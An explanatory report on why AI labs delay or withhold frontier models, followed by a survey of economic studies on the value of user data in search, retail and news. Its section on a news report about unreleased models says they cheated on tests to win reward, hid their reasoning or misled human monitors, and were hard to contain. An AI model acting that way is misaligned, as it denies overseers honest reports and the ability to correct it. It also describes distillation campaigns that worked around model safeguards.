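Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, since it competes with the companies it names and wants the US government to restrict their access to chips. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), make similar accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They name six companies, describe distillation as the core of how those companies develop AI, and say it makes development much faster and cheaper.

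Chinese critics object to the accusations themselves. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, and labs routinely distil their own models, but it objects to companies copying other people's models in secret and without permission. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, saying it had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

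Withholding a model seems to protect it from distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Uren thinks the export controls on Fable and Mythos in June would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of those models, but only because they stopped everyone from using them. He expects Chinese companies to get round anything short of a ban, because a large grey market already sells access to American models, and its operators can sell records of customers' questions and the models' replies.

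Weaker defences have had mixed results. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3. Labs can also hide a model's detailed reasoning, check customers' identities or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, so a lab that uses them loses less by releasing a model.

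A lab that fears distillation has a reason to withhold a model until its rivals can match it on their own, but little reason after that. Most documented cases of distillation involve Chinese companies, so they are weaker evidence of how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would learn from one another's models.

### Reasons to hide a model as well

A lab that withholds its best model may still want rivals to know it exists. In an online discussion of Anthropic's strategy, one commenter suggested that a leading lab could hold a better model in reserve. A rival would see little point in spending $10 billion to catch up, because the leader could release the reserve model and retake the lead. This would deter the rival only if it knew or suspected that the reserve model existed.

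A lab that wants to hide a model also has to keep it off the market, so the motives for secrecy need to be distinguished from other motives for not selling a model.

| Motive | Reason to withhold the model? | Reason to conceal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a research tool from rivals | Yes | A little, since news of a breakthrough shows rivals what is possible |
| Save computing power for research | Yes, though a high price may do | No |
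| Build better products | Only from those who want direct access | No, since products need publicity |
| Profit from trading | Yes | Yes, since others could copy or counter the strategy |
| Prevent distillation | Yes | No |
| Deter rivals from investing | Yes | No, since they have to know about the model |
| Avoid alarming rivals | Only in order to conceal it | Yes |
| Avoid government control | Only in order to conceal it | Yes |

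The last two motives come from a forum post about secret intelligence explosions, periods in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they soon far surpass human intelligence. The post's author thinks a lab might hide one for fear that rivals would race harder, or that the government would slow the project, shut it down or take it over. Stix and colleagues also suggest that labs may stop sharing information about their most advanced systems to make the race less intense.

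The author adds that a government might itself want secrecy, either for military advantage or because a hostile state could steal the model and quickly catch up. In that case, officials would know about the model but the public would not. A lab that feared a government takeover would have to hide its progress from officials too. That would be harder, and it would be illegal wherever the lab must report on internal use.

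One obvious objection is that labs need customers. The author replies that a lab could keep selling weaker models, or give trading firms limited access to stronger ones. That would bring in revenue, but it does not answer the author's own point that training powerful models might require data from people using an up-to-date model.

The author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and points out that energy companies paid for Gorgon, a $54 billion gas project, without government money. But investors in a gas field know what they are buying, whereas a lab would have to persuade its backers to pay for a model it was hiding from almost everyone.

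The author thinks a company could limit leaks by having a few researchers direct thousands of AI workers, because it could monitor every message the AIs send and erase their memories. This helps only once AI can do most of the research, because until then many people would have to know about the secret work.

The author concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". One commenter replied that the evidence so far is against secrecy. Labs do seem to like publicity, even for models that the public cannot use. Anthropic published a long report on Mythos Preview. In 2025 OpenAI announced that an internal model had performed at gold-medal level in the top mathematics competition, though AI Frontiers wrote that customers would have to wait months for it. Some people interviewed by Field and colleagues also thought that a culture of boasting would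 work against secrecy. But labs can boast about some models while keeping quiet about others, which outsiders would not hear about.

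## How long labs have used models before releasing them

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, about seven months later. It said it had spent six of those months making the model safer. In November 2022, it launched ChatGPT on an older model. For more than three months, millions of people used ChatGPT while OpenAI's staff had GPT-4, a much better model that the company had not announced.

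Anthropic also had a model ready shortly before ChatGPT came out. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was and did not want to set off a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success.

The table adds the main cases from 2026.

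| Model | First known internal use or end of training | Limited release | Public release | Stated reason for the delay | Did the public know meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Ready shortly before November 2022 | – | About six months later | Unsure of its safety; no wish to start a race | Amodei described the delay afterwards |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | February 2023, unannounced, inside Microsoft's Bing | March 14, 2023 | Safety work | Not officially |
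| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None; the newer Fable 5 followed on June 9 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | From April 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before June 9, 2026 | June 9 (Mythos 5) | June 9 (Fable 5), but unavailable from June 12 to July 1 | US export controls | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Before June 26, 2026 | June 26 | July 9 (scheduled) | Request from the US government | From June 26 |
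| Claude research versions used for mathematics | By August 10, 2026 | None known | None known | Not yet safe enough, according to people who spoke to Mills | Yes, through published results |
| OpenAI models used for mathematics | By September 2026 | None known | None known | Not yet safe enough, according to people who spoke to Mills | Yes, through published results |

### When a delay starts and ends

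The length of a delay depends on when one starts counting. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, but they started with an unfinished version, so for at least part of that time they used a weaker model than partners later received. The seven months for GPT-4 run from the end of training, excluding any use of earlier snapshots. GPT-4's delay may have been longer if counted, like Mythos Preview's, from the first internal use of an unfinished version.

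Company statements can be too vague to show how long a lab had a model before releasing it. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The company had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024. Depending on which one he meant, Anthropic could have had the model for anywhere from two to nine months before release.

The end of a delay can be unclear too, because a lab can release a model while holding back some of its abilities. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for dangerous topics. According to Anthropic's system card, when a classifier detects a cybersecurity request in the company's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Customers who bought Fable 5 in June therefore did not get the cybersecurity skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.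 They got part of it later, when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

These dates are so imprecise that it is hard to tell whether delays have become longer or shorter, but labs are clearly releasing models more often. At the six-week pace OpenAI set with GPT-5.5, customers would receive about five newer models during a delay as long as GPT-4's.

### What Anthropic sold while it withheld Mythos

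Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab deciding not to sell its best model. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for much of 2019 because it did not know what effect convincing machine-written text might have. Zvi thinks that worry was reasonable at the time, though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. He considers the danger from Mythos far more concrete, because a public release would have let anyone with a credit card find ways into nearly all the world's software.

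While Mythos Preview was available only to partners, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were both less capable. This resembles the strategy a researcher described to Field and colleagues, except that Anthropic's stated reason was safety, not cost or copying.

Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which was modestly more capable than Mythos Preview outside the areas Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic seems to have been in a hurry to release it. A classifier that catches almost every dangerous request will also block many harmless ones, and making it more precise takes time. Anthropic says it put coverage ahead of precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and planned to improve the classifiers afterwards. This is good evidence for the commercial view, because the company chose to sell an irritating product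 sooner rather than wait until it had perfected it.

But the commercial view does not explain why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when no rule required it to. A footnote in the model's system card says the decision did not follow from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. In the card, Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks remained low.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written about four months after staff first used Mythos, argues that Anthropic should probably have released the model soon after training it. Its author did not think Mythos posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and worried that the wait was widening the gap between internal and public models. This view of the risk is compatible with Zvi's concern, since a wave of break-ins could do enormous damage without being a global catastrophe. The disagreement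 shows how much discretion a lab has over when to release a model, and another company with the same test results might have sold Mythos in April.

### Delays imposed by government

The US government caused two of the delays in the table. The export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days, starting three days after Fable 5 went on sale. OpenAI also ran a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which was due to last 13 days.

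These delays are little evidence of what labs would choose, because Anthropic had already launched its model and OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the norm. The prediction that both companies would want to sell was right, but wanting to sell did not mean they could, at least for a few weeks.

When a government delays a model's public release, it may also delay the lab's internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the controls on Fable may have had this effect. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 applied to customers, so OpenAI's own researchers could presumably keep using the model.

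Further delays of this kind seem likely. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues the government now has a licensing system in practice. If labs routinely gave officials the full 30 days, the time between finishing a model and releasing it would grow by as much as a month, unless labs did their own safety testing during that time.

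Other laws add work before release. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a report with assessments of catastrophic risk before they release a frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires notification, testing and security measures for models trained with the most computing power. A lab can do much of this while it finishes a model, so the delay may be short. But if a lab has to finish the paperwork before it sells a model and not before its staff use it, internal use will tend to last longer.

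### The mathematicians' models

In the second half of 2026, the public learned about several unreleased models through results the models had proved. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

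On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Mills reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased research version of Claude. On December 2 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, and by late November an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce solutions to hundreds of other problems.

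The research version of August may not be the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the gap between August 10 and November 20 doesn't show that Anthropic kept one model to itself for more than three months. The August version could have been an early form of a model that Anthropic has since released, such as Fable 5.2, which went on sale on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that before release the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

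The proofs are also an imperfect measure of how far ahead the internal models are. A lab can use much more computing power on one problem than a customer would pay for, and it can have a leading mathematician direct the work. These advantages may explain some of the difference between what Anthropic's staff and its customers have achieved. To find out how much, outsiders would need to give the public model the same problem, help and computing power.

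Staff may also know what a model can do for some time before they tell anyone. Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but said he "just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He had evidently delayed announcing the result, though he did not say for how long. So a model's first published achievement shows only that the lab had the model by that date.

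### The Axios report and the November pause

Mills's November 24 report for the news site Axios is the most detailed account so far of the "far more powerful" models that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. According to its more than two dozen sources, the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. The most advanced ones also sometimes hid their reasoning or misled human monitors about it.

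According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that such models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The debate about reserving future models for internal use has spread to the wider research community. Under one proposal, customers would still benefit from these models through products for business, science and mathematics. Big Technology had predicted a similar arrangement for commercial reasons.

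The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Alarmed employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the mathematical results support the claim that both companies have much stronger models, and Amodei confirmed part of the rest of the report within a week. It is less clear that the companies will keep future models internal. The report describes a debate about this, and some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profits over safety, so they evidently expect commercial pressure to favour release.

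An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

On November 30 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The company had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, and it had delayed some launches until it could improve them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this passage but confuses the pause with Anthropic's separate decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the training delay as a pause in release. The release pause has no fixed length and will last until Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers.

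The pause was still in force in early December. It does not affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2. It covers only general release, so Anthropic can presumably still offer new models to vetted partners. Amodei did not say when the pause began. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before his essay, so either the pause started after that release or Anthropic did not count Fable 5.2 as a new frontier model.

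Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment" of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and improved its monitoring. Neither side of the debate had paid much attention to the possibility that a lab might delay internal use too. If it does, a later release date doesn't necessarily mean a longer period of internal use.

### Safety, government, computing power or advantage

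Labs gave safety as the reason for most of their voluntary delays, but they might have said this whatever the real reason was. Withholding a model also saves computing power and keeps the model from rivals, and a lab could have all three reasons but mention only safety because it is the most respectable.

A lab's stated reason for delaying a release is more believable if the lab releases a model soon after solving the problem. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had classifiers that could block the cybersecurity skills that had worried it, and it put a slightly better model on general sale. A lab that mainly wanted to save computing power or keep the model to itself would have had little reason to do that, especially so quickly. Commercial advantage also doesn't easily explain the delay in releasing the first Claude, since it helped OpenAI.

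The current pause will allow another such test. If Anthropic improves its classifiers and then releases the models it has been holding, its explanation will look sound. If it keeps them internal even after improving the classifiers, people will have good reason to suspect that it wants the computing power or the research advantage.

The signs of commercial advantage in 2026 concern what customers may do with a model more than when they get it. Fable 5's classifiers also detect attempts to distil the model or to use it for frontier AI development, such as building systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic says it added the classifiers because it was worried about speeding up other developers that might have weaker safeguards, but they also protect its lead. Such restrictions let a lab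 earn revenue from its best model while keeping some of the research advantage for itself, which makes withholding the whole model less attractive.

It is too early to separate the causes of the delay in releasing the November models. The people who spoke to Axios described safety problems, but the same models had made rapid advances in AI research, where a lab would gain most from exclusive use. If the models are both dangerous to sell and valuable to keep, a lab has reasons of both safety and self-interest to withhold them, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more.

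### The delays nobody can count

The table includes only cases that someone eventually made public. If a lab used a model for a year, replaced it with a better one and never mentioned it, the table would not include that model. This selection problem makes any average of the known delays unreliable.

Suppose a lab builds ten models. It releases eight of them two months after first using them and publishes the dates. It uses the other two internally for a year each without disclosing them. Outsiders would calculate an average of two months of internal use, but the average across all ten models is four. The published dates would leave out 24 of the 40 months of internal use.

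Models that are still unreleased also make delays hard to measure, because the delay so far is only a minimum. Leaving these models out makes delays look shorter than they are, because the models a lab holds longest are the most likely to be unreleased at the time of the count.

The published record is also biased somewhat toward long delays, because labs draw attention to unusual ones. Anthropic gave a detailed chronology for Mythos Preview partly because it had never before published a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale. A routine release after three weeks of internal use attracts less interest, and its dates may never be published. We therefore can't assume that the true average is longer than the published one, although labs have the most reason to hide the longest delays.

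Labs also choose which reasons to state publicly. A company gains some credit for announcing that it gave up revenue for safety, but none for announcing that it kept a research tool from its competitors. No lab in the table gives commercial advantage as its reason, but this is therefore weak evidence that none has acted on it.

Amodei's essay shows how incomplete the public record is. He mentioned that Anthropic had delayed several launches and restricted a model inside the company, but the passage does not name the models or give dates, so the table cannot include those delays. If he had left out two sentences, outsiders might not have known about the delays.

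GPT-4 is the closest known case to long secret use of a model, though the secrecy was incomplete. OpenAI had shown it to outside testers and to Microsoft, which built a version into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed this only on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, so for about five weeks members of the public were using the model without being told what it was. OpenAI maintained this partial secrecy while competing for customers and investors, and the public learned how long it had had the model because OpenAI chose to release it and say so.

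## What user data has been worth in search, retail and news

A lab that withholds its best model can still collect data from customers of an older one, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT while it held back GPT-4. Its loss depends on how much its products would improve with more data, or with data on how people use a better product. Economists have studied the value of user data mainly in search engines, online shops and news sites, which were collecting it long before chatbots became popular.

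### When data protects the leader

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model two firms that improve their products by learning from their customers. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, as in a navigation app. In within-user learning, it improves the product only for that customer, as with a smart thermostat that learns when its owner likes the house warm. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, because a rival's product would have to learn their habits from scratch, but it does nothing to attract new ones.

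The 2020 working paper version sets out the mathematics. Each product has a standalone value, which does not depend on data, and a learning value f(N), which rises with N, the number of periods in which the firm has sold its product, until the firm has nothing left to learn. A challenger (firm 2) takes the market from the leader (firm 1) if its product's standalone value is higher by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f₁(N₁ + j) − f₂(N₂ + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

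Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the firms care about the next period compared with this one. Δ is a weighted average of the leader's learning advantage now and in every later period, calculated as if each firm won all the customers from now on.

Suppose the leader has learned all it can from its data, which makes its product worth $10 more to each customer. The challenger has no data, but would gain $2 of learning value in each period it sold, up to the same $10. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, then Δ, the lead in quality the challenger needs before counting the value of data, is about $2.63. This is less than $10 because the challenger can sell at a loss at first and earn the money back after it catches up. If the challenger had an algorithm that could get $15 of value from the data, at $3 a period, Δ would be about −$1.06, and the challenger could win even with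 a slightly worse product.

The same condition shows how far a leader can hold back without losing the market. In the first case, a firm selling its second-best product would keep the market as long as that product's standalone value was less than $2.63 below its rival's. If the difference were larger, the rival would get all the customers and their data from then on. Real markets rarely tip so completely, but the model shows that a lead in data gives a firm some room to sell a product that isn't its best.

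It also assumes that the challenger can afford its early losses and that everyone knows how fast each firm will learn. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a more pessimistic model by Prüfer and Schottmüller, in which user data makes innovation cheaper, so a leader can quickly copy a small rival's improvement for less than the rival spent on it. Investors foresee this and do not fund the rival, and the leader, without a challenger, innovates less too.

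### Why extra data usually helps less

Returns to data tend to diminish because, when a firm estimates an average from independent records, the typical error falls with the square root of the number of records. If a forecast is off by 10 percent with 1 million records, it will be off by about 7.1 percent with 2 million. The second million removes 2.9 percentage points of error, the third 1.3 and the fourth 0.8. Halving the error to 5 percent takes 4 million records, and halving it again takes 16 million.

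Under this rule, a rival with a quarter of the leader's data has twice the leader's error, but that matters less as both firms grow. When the leader has 4 million records and the rival has 1 million, their errors are 5 and 10 percent. When they have 400 million and 100 million, their errors are 0.5 and 1 percent, a difference many customers would not notice.

Small firms can still get stuck with little data. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) describes firms that use data to predict which way of making a product will suit their customers best, and that get more data by producing more. While data is scarce, it has increasing returns, because better predictions lead to more production and hence more data. A firm with little data earns little, so it produces little and gets little new data. It may therefore sell at a loss, or give its product away, to collect data faster.

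In the long run diminishing returns dominate, because no amount of data can reduce prediction error below zero and some events can't be predicted. Data also loses value as customers' tastes change, so a firm has to keep collecting it just to stay where it is. Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for data that helps a firm invent better technology, because this use of data could sustain growth indefinitely. Their main model covers the more ordinary use of data to run a business and assumes many competing firms, none large enough to set prices.

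### When returns do not diminish

The square-root rule applies when a firm collects more observations of the same kind, as a film service does when it gains a million members. A firm can also add variables by learning more about each customer, such as what its members think of a thousand more films.

Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, shows that adding variables can bring increasing returns. He assumes that a firm has enough customers to know almost exactly how each pair of variables is related, and that some pairs are strongly correlated and others weakly. In the simplest case, where correlations average zero, the share of the variation that k variables explain depends on the product of k, the variance of the correlations, and the average of 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share that k − 1 variables already explain. The last factor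 rises from 1 when those variables explain nothing to 2 when they explain half, so each new variable adds more than the one before, until there is nothing left to explain.

This makes sense if new information helps a firm interpret the data it already has. If someone gives a comedy a bad rating, they may dislike comedies or just its star. Their ratings of the star's other films help show which, so the first rating becomes more useful.

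Schaefer then trained a recommendation algorithm on MovieLens, a public set of about a million film ratings, and measured how its errors changed as he added films. The improvement from each further film kept growing up to 2,000 films, the most the data allowed. However, when correlations between variables tend to be positive, the first variables carry much of the same information, so returns diminish at first and increase only later. If all the correlations are nearly the same, returns diminish throughout. A study that uses only a few variables could therefore miss the increase. Schaefer thinks this may have happened to Lee and Wright, who found diminishing returns in a recommendation system but used only nine variables.

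Better algorithms can also make up for missing data. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, finds that data and algorithms strengthen each other when a firm has little of either, but that one can replace the other once a firm has a lot of it. A leader with a very large stock of data can then lose ground to a rival with better algorithms.

### Amazon's forecasts and a news site's recommendations

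Amazon forecasts weekly sales of each product to decide how much to stock. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues used the company's own records to test whether these forecasts improved with more products in a category or with a longer sales history for each product. A longer history made forecasts more accurate, though each extra week helped less than the one before. Adding products made almost no difference in most categories.

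Forecasts also improved over time in ways that neither kind of data explained, which suggests that Amazon's methods were getting better. The study covers only Amazon, a very large company where Bajari worked, and it cannot show how much a small shop would gain from Amazon's records. Schaefer also points out that the study assumes a fixed set of factors behind sales patterns, so it does not test what happens when a firm learns more about each customer.

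*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) reports an experiment on a news site in which an algorithm chose stories for some readers and a human editor chose for others. The algorithm got more clicks on average, but the editor did relatively better when the site had little data on a reader. A news site therefore needs some data on each reader before personalisation is worthwhile. Schaefer counts the study among those that find diminishing returns to data, in this case because a reader's first visits are worth more than later ones. But clicks are a narrow measure of success, because a reader may click on a story and regret it.

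### Search engines with less data

Search engines have received the most attention, partly because of the long legal dispute over Google's dominance. They use clicks to adjust their rankings. If most people who search for a phrase choose the third result, the engine can move it to the top.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when search engines changed how long they kept personal data in their search records. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Microsoft's Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Yahoo raised its period to 18 months in April 2011, saying it needed more data to compete. Using data on web visits in the United Kingdom, Chiou and Tucker checked whether people who had just used one of these engines became more likely to go on to another search page, a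 sign that the first results had disappointed them. They compared any change with the change at engines whose policies stayed the same.

They found no sign that results got worse. In the two months before and after Bing's change, the share of its visitors who went on to a typical search page fell by about 0.05 percentage points relative to the other engines. The average share across the whole sample was 0.85 percent, and the fall is small enough to be chance. Over six months the estimate was similar but much less precise, so it could not rule out a rise of about a quarter in repeat searches.

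The study is weaker evidence against the value of data than it first seems, because the new policies mainly required the engines to make old records anonymous. Bing, for instance, deleted the IP addresses attached to searches after six months. An engine could still learn from anonymous records that people who typed a certain phrase usually clicked on a certain page. The results therefore suggest that linking old searches to particular people had little value, but they are much weaker evidence about what an engine would lose if it had never seen those searches. Repeat searches are also a crude measure, since people may accept a mediocre result without trying again.

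Schaefer and Sapi (2023) studied searches on Yahoo and found that results improved as more people searched for the same phrase. They measured quality by click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result. This rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points as the number of searches went from 1 to 5,000, according to a comparison in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). The engine learned faster when it could also track individual users' behaviour, which fits Schaefer's theory that knowing more about each user makes the rest of the data more useful. But the study was observational, and popular searches may differ from unpopular ones in how hard they are to answer.

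Klein and colleagues avoided that problem by changing the amount of data themselves. They worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine that built its own index of the web. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries 12 times with the same algorithm, using amounts of click data that ranged from a thousandth of what it had to all of it. People who did not know where the results came from then rated their quality for about 500 of the queries. The researchers divided the queries into five groups by popularity.

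| Queries by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2 percent | 72.1 | 11% | Little after the first fifth of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8 percent | 9.8 | 6% | Little after the first fifth |
| Next 4 percent | 3.2 | 10% | Little after the first fifth |
| Next 20 percent | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving with all the data |
| Remaining 75 percent | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving with all the data |

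Cliqz learned nearly all it could from clicks even for queries that came up only about three times a week. For the two rarest groups of queries, which made up 74 percent of traffic, results were much worse and were still improving when the data ran out. The raters found Cliqz, Google and Bing about equally good on popular queries. On rare ones, Cliqz fell far behind, while Google's results were only slightly worse than on popular ones.

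This is the best evidence that a lack of user data can hold back a small competitor. It does not show that Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, because Google may also have a better algorithm for rare queries. The experiment probably understates the value of data in one respect, since Cliqz used an algorithm developed with all its data even when it simulated having less. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

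A Chinese search engine ran a similar test on a more direct kind of help, the search suggestions it normally bought from the market leader to supplement its own. Klein and colleagues report that when Lei, Chen and Sen withheld those suggestions from randomly chosen users, the click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. The engine could adapt its own algorithm to the loss, so the result is closer than the Cliqz figures to what would happen in practice, but it covers only suggestions, not search results.

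### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues tried to estimate how much a larger competitor would gain. They took 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of receiving in the previous year and followed them for the next year as searches accumulated. People who search for a news event on the first day may click more readily than those who search for it a month later, whatever results they see, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a change in the top result.

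Click-through rates rose by about the same amount each time the number of searches doubled, so going from 500 searches to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The researchers estimate that with Google's data, Bing would raise its average click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. This gain is real but small, given that Google has about 90 percent of the world search market.

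They also tested whether users would notice. In an experiment with 2,354 people in the United States, they offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent switched. A third of those who switched stayed with Bing after the payments ended, many of them because it was better than they had expected. For some of the people who tried Bing, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of its results. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

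The researchers combined the two parts to simulate a rule that gave Bing all of Google's click data. Google's share of US desktop searches stayed at 88.9 percent. If users had known how good Bing already was, Google's share would have fallen by about 9 percentage points. Users' habits and their ignorance of Bing's quality seem to protect Google much more than its data does.

The researchers call their estimate of data's value the most speculative part of the study. They extrapolated from new queries to very popular ones, and clicks on the top result may not capture everything users want. The experiment is also too small to rule out a drop of up to 9 points when results get worse. But even when they assumed the strongest response consistent with their evidence, data sharing mattered less than correcting people's beliefs about Bing.

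### The data-sharing order

In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken competition law. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, declined to make Google sell Chrome, but ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some records of how users interact with its results. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing requirement during the appeal. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already gives other search engines the right to ask Google for data on users' searches.

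The two experimental studies give different predictions about such rules. Klein and colleagues think that sharing data is probably necessary for more competition, though not sufficient, because it would help small engines with the rare queries they handle worst. The simulation for Bing suggests that sharing would hardly change market shares. Both could be right, since a small engine could improve a lot without many people finding out.

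Hagiu and Wright argue that a challenger that expects to receive the leader's data later has less reason to cut its prices now to win customers and collect its own data. This can leave customers worse off, most likely when the challenger's product is good enough to put pressure on the leader but not good enough to win without the shared data.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement can be explained by which cases the extra data covers. A search engine quickly learns nearly everything it can from clicks on common queries. More data remains valuable for rare queries, and how many queries are rare depends partly on the engine's size. Nearly three quarters of Cliqz's traffic came from queries it received about once a week, while about 39 percent of Bing searches were for queries it received fewer than 100 times in a year. A query that is new to a small engine may be routine for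 a large one, so the same million records would be worth more to the small engine.

The studies also differ in whether they add breadth or depth to the data. Amazon gained almost nothing from records of more products, but it gained from longer records of each product. Schaefer's predictions improved at an increasing rate with more films, and Yahoo learned faster when it could follow individual users. A company that knows a little about a billion people may therefore gain a lot by learning more about each of them, even if data on another billion people would add little.

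Data also loses value as it ages. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues measured this for text in *Time and the Value of Data* (2022). They trained next-word prediction models on 100 megabytes of text from various periods, then calculated how much fresh text would have given equally good predictions. After seven to eight years, the old text was worth about half as much as fresh text, or about 9 percent less each year if the loss is steady. Data on the news ages much faster, because people want to read about today's events. This may help to explain why Chiou and Tucker found that search engines lost so little when they anonymised records more than a few months old. Ageing also limits how long a firm can rely on the data it already has.

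The researchers may also have had interests of their own. Tucker has received funding from Google for other research, one of Allcott's co-authors has consulted for Google in legal cases, and three members of that team, including Allcott, used to work at Microsoft Research. These connections could bias the results in different directions and do not invalidate them, but they are a reason to prefer experiments whose methods others can check.

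### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in profit

An extra record can add as much to profit as the one before it, or more, even when it improves accuracy less. *Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of software that warns drivers of collisions, which may reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data but need far more to reach 99.99 percent. A system that misses one danger in ten is of little use, and the last few points of accuracy could make it safe enough to sell widely.

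The effect is especially large when a task has many steps. A program that has to get 100 steps right in a row will finish the task correctly 37 percent of the time if it makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, and 90 percent of the time if it makes a mistake on 0.1 percent. Under the square-root rule, that improvement takes 100 times as much data, but it could be worth the cost, because customers might pay a great deal for the more reliable program and nothing for the other.

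A small improvement can also pay because a company is large. If better forecasts reduced the cost of unsold stock by an amount equal to 0.1 percent of sales, a retailer with $500 billion in annual sales would save $500 million a year, while a shop with $1 million in sales would save $1,000, less than the analysis would cost.

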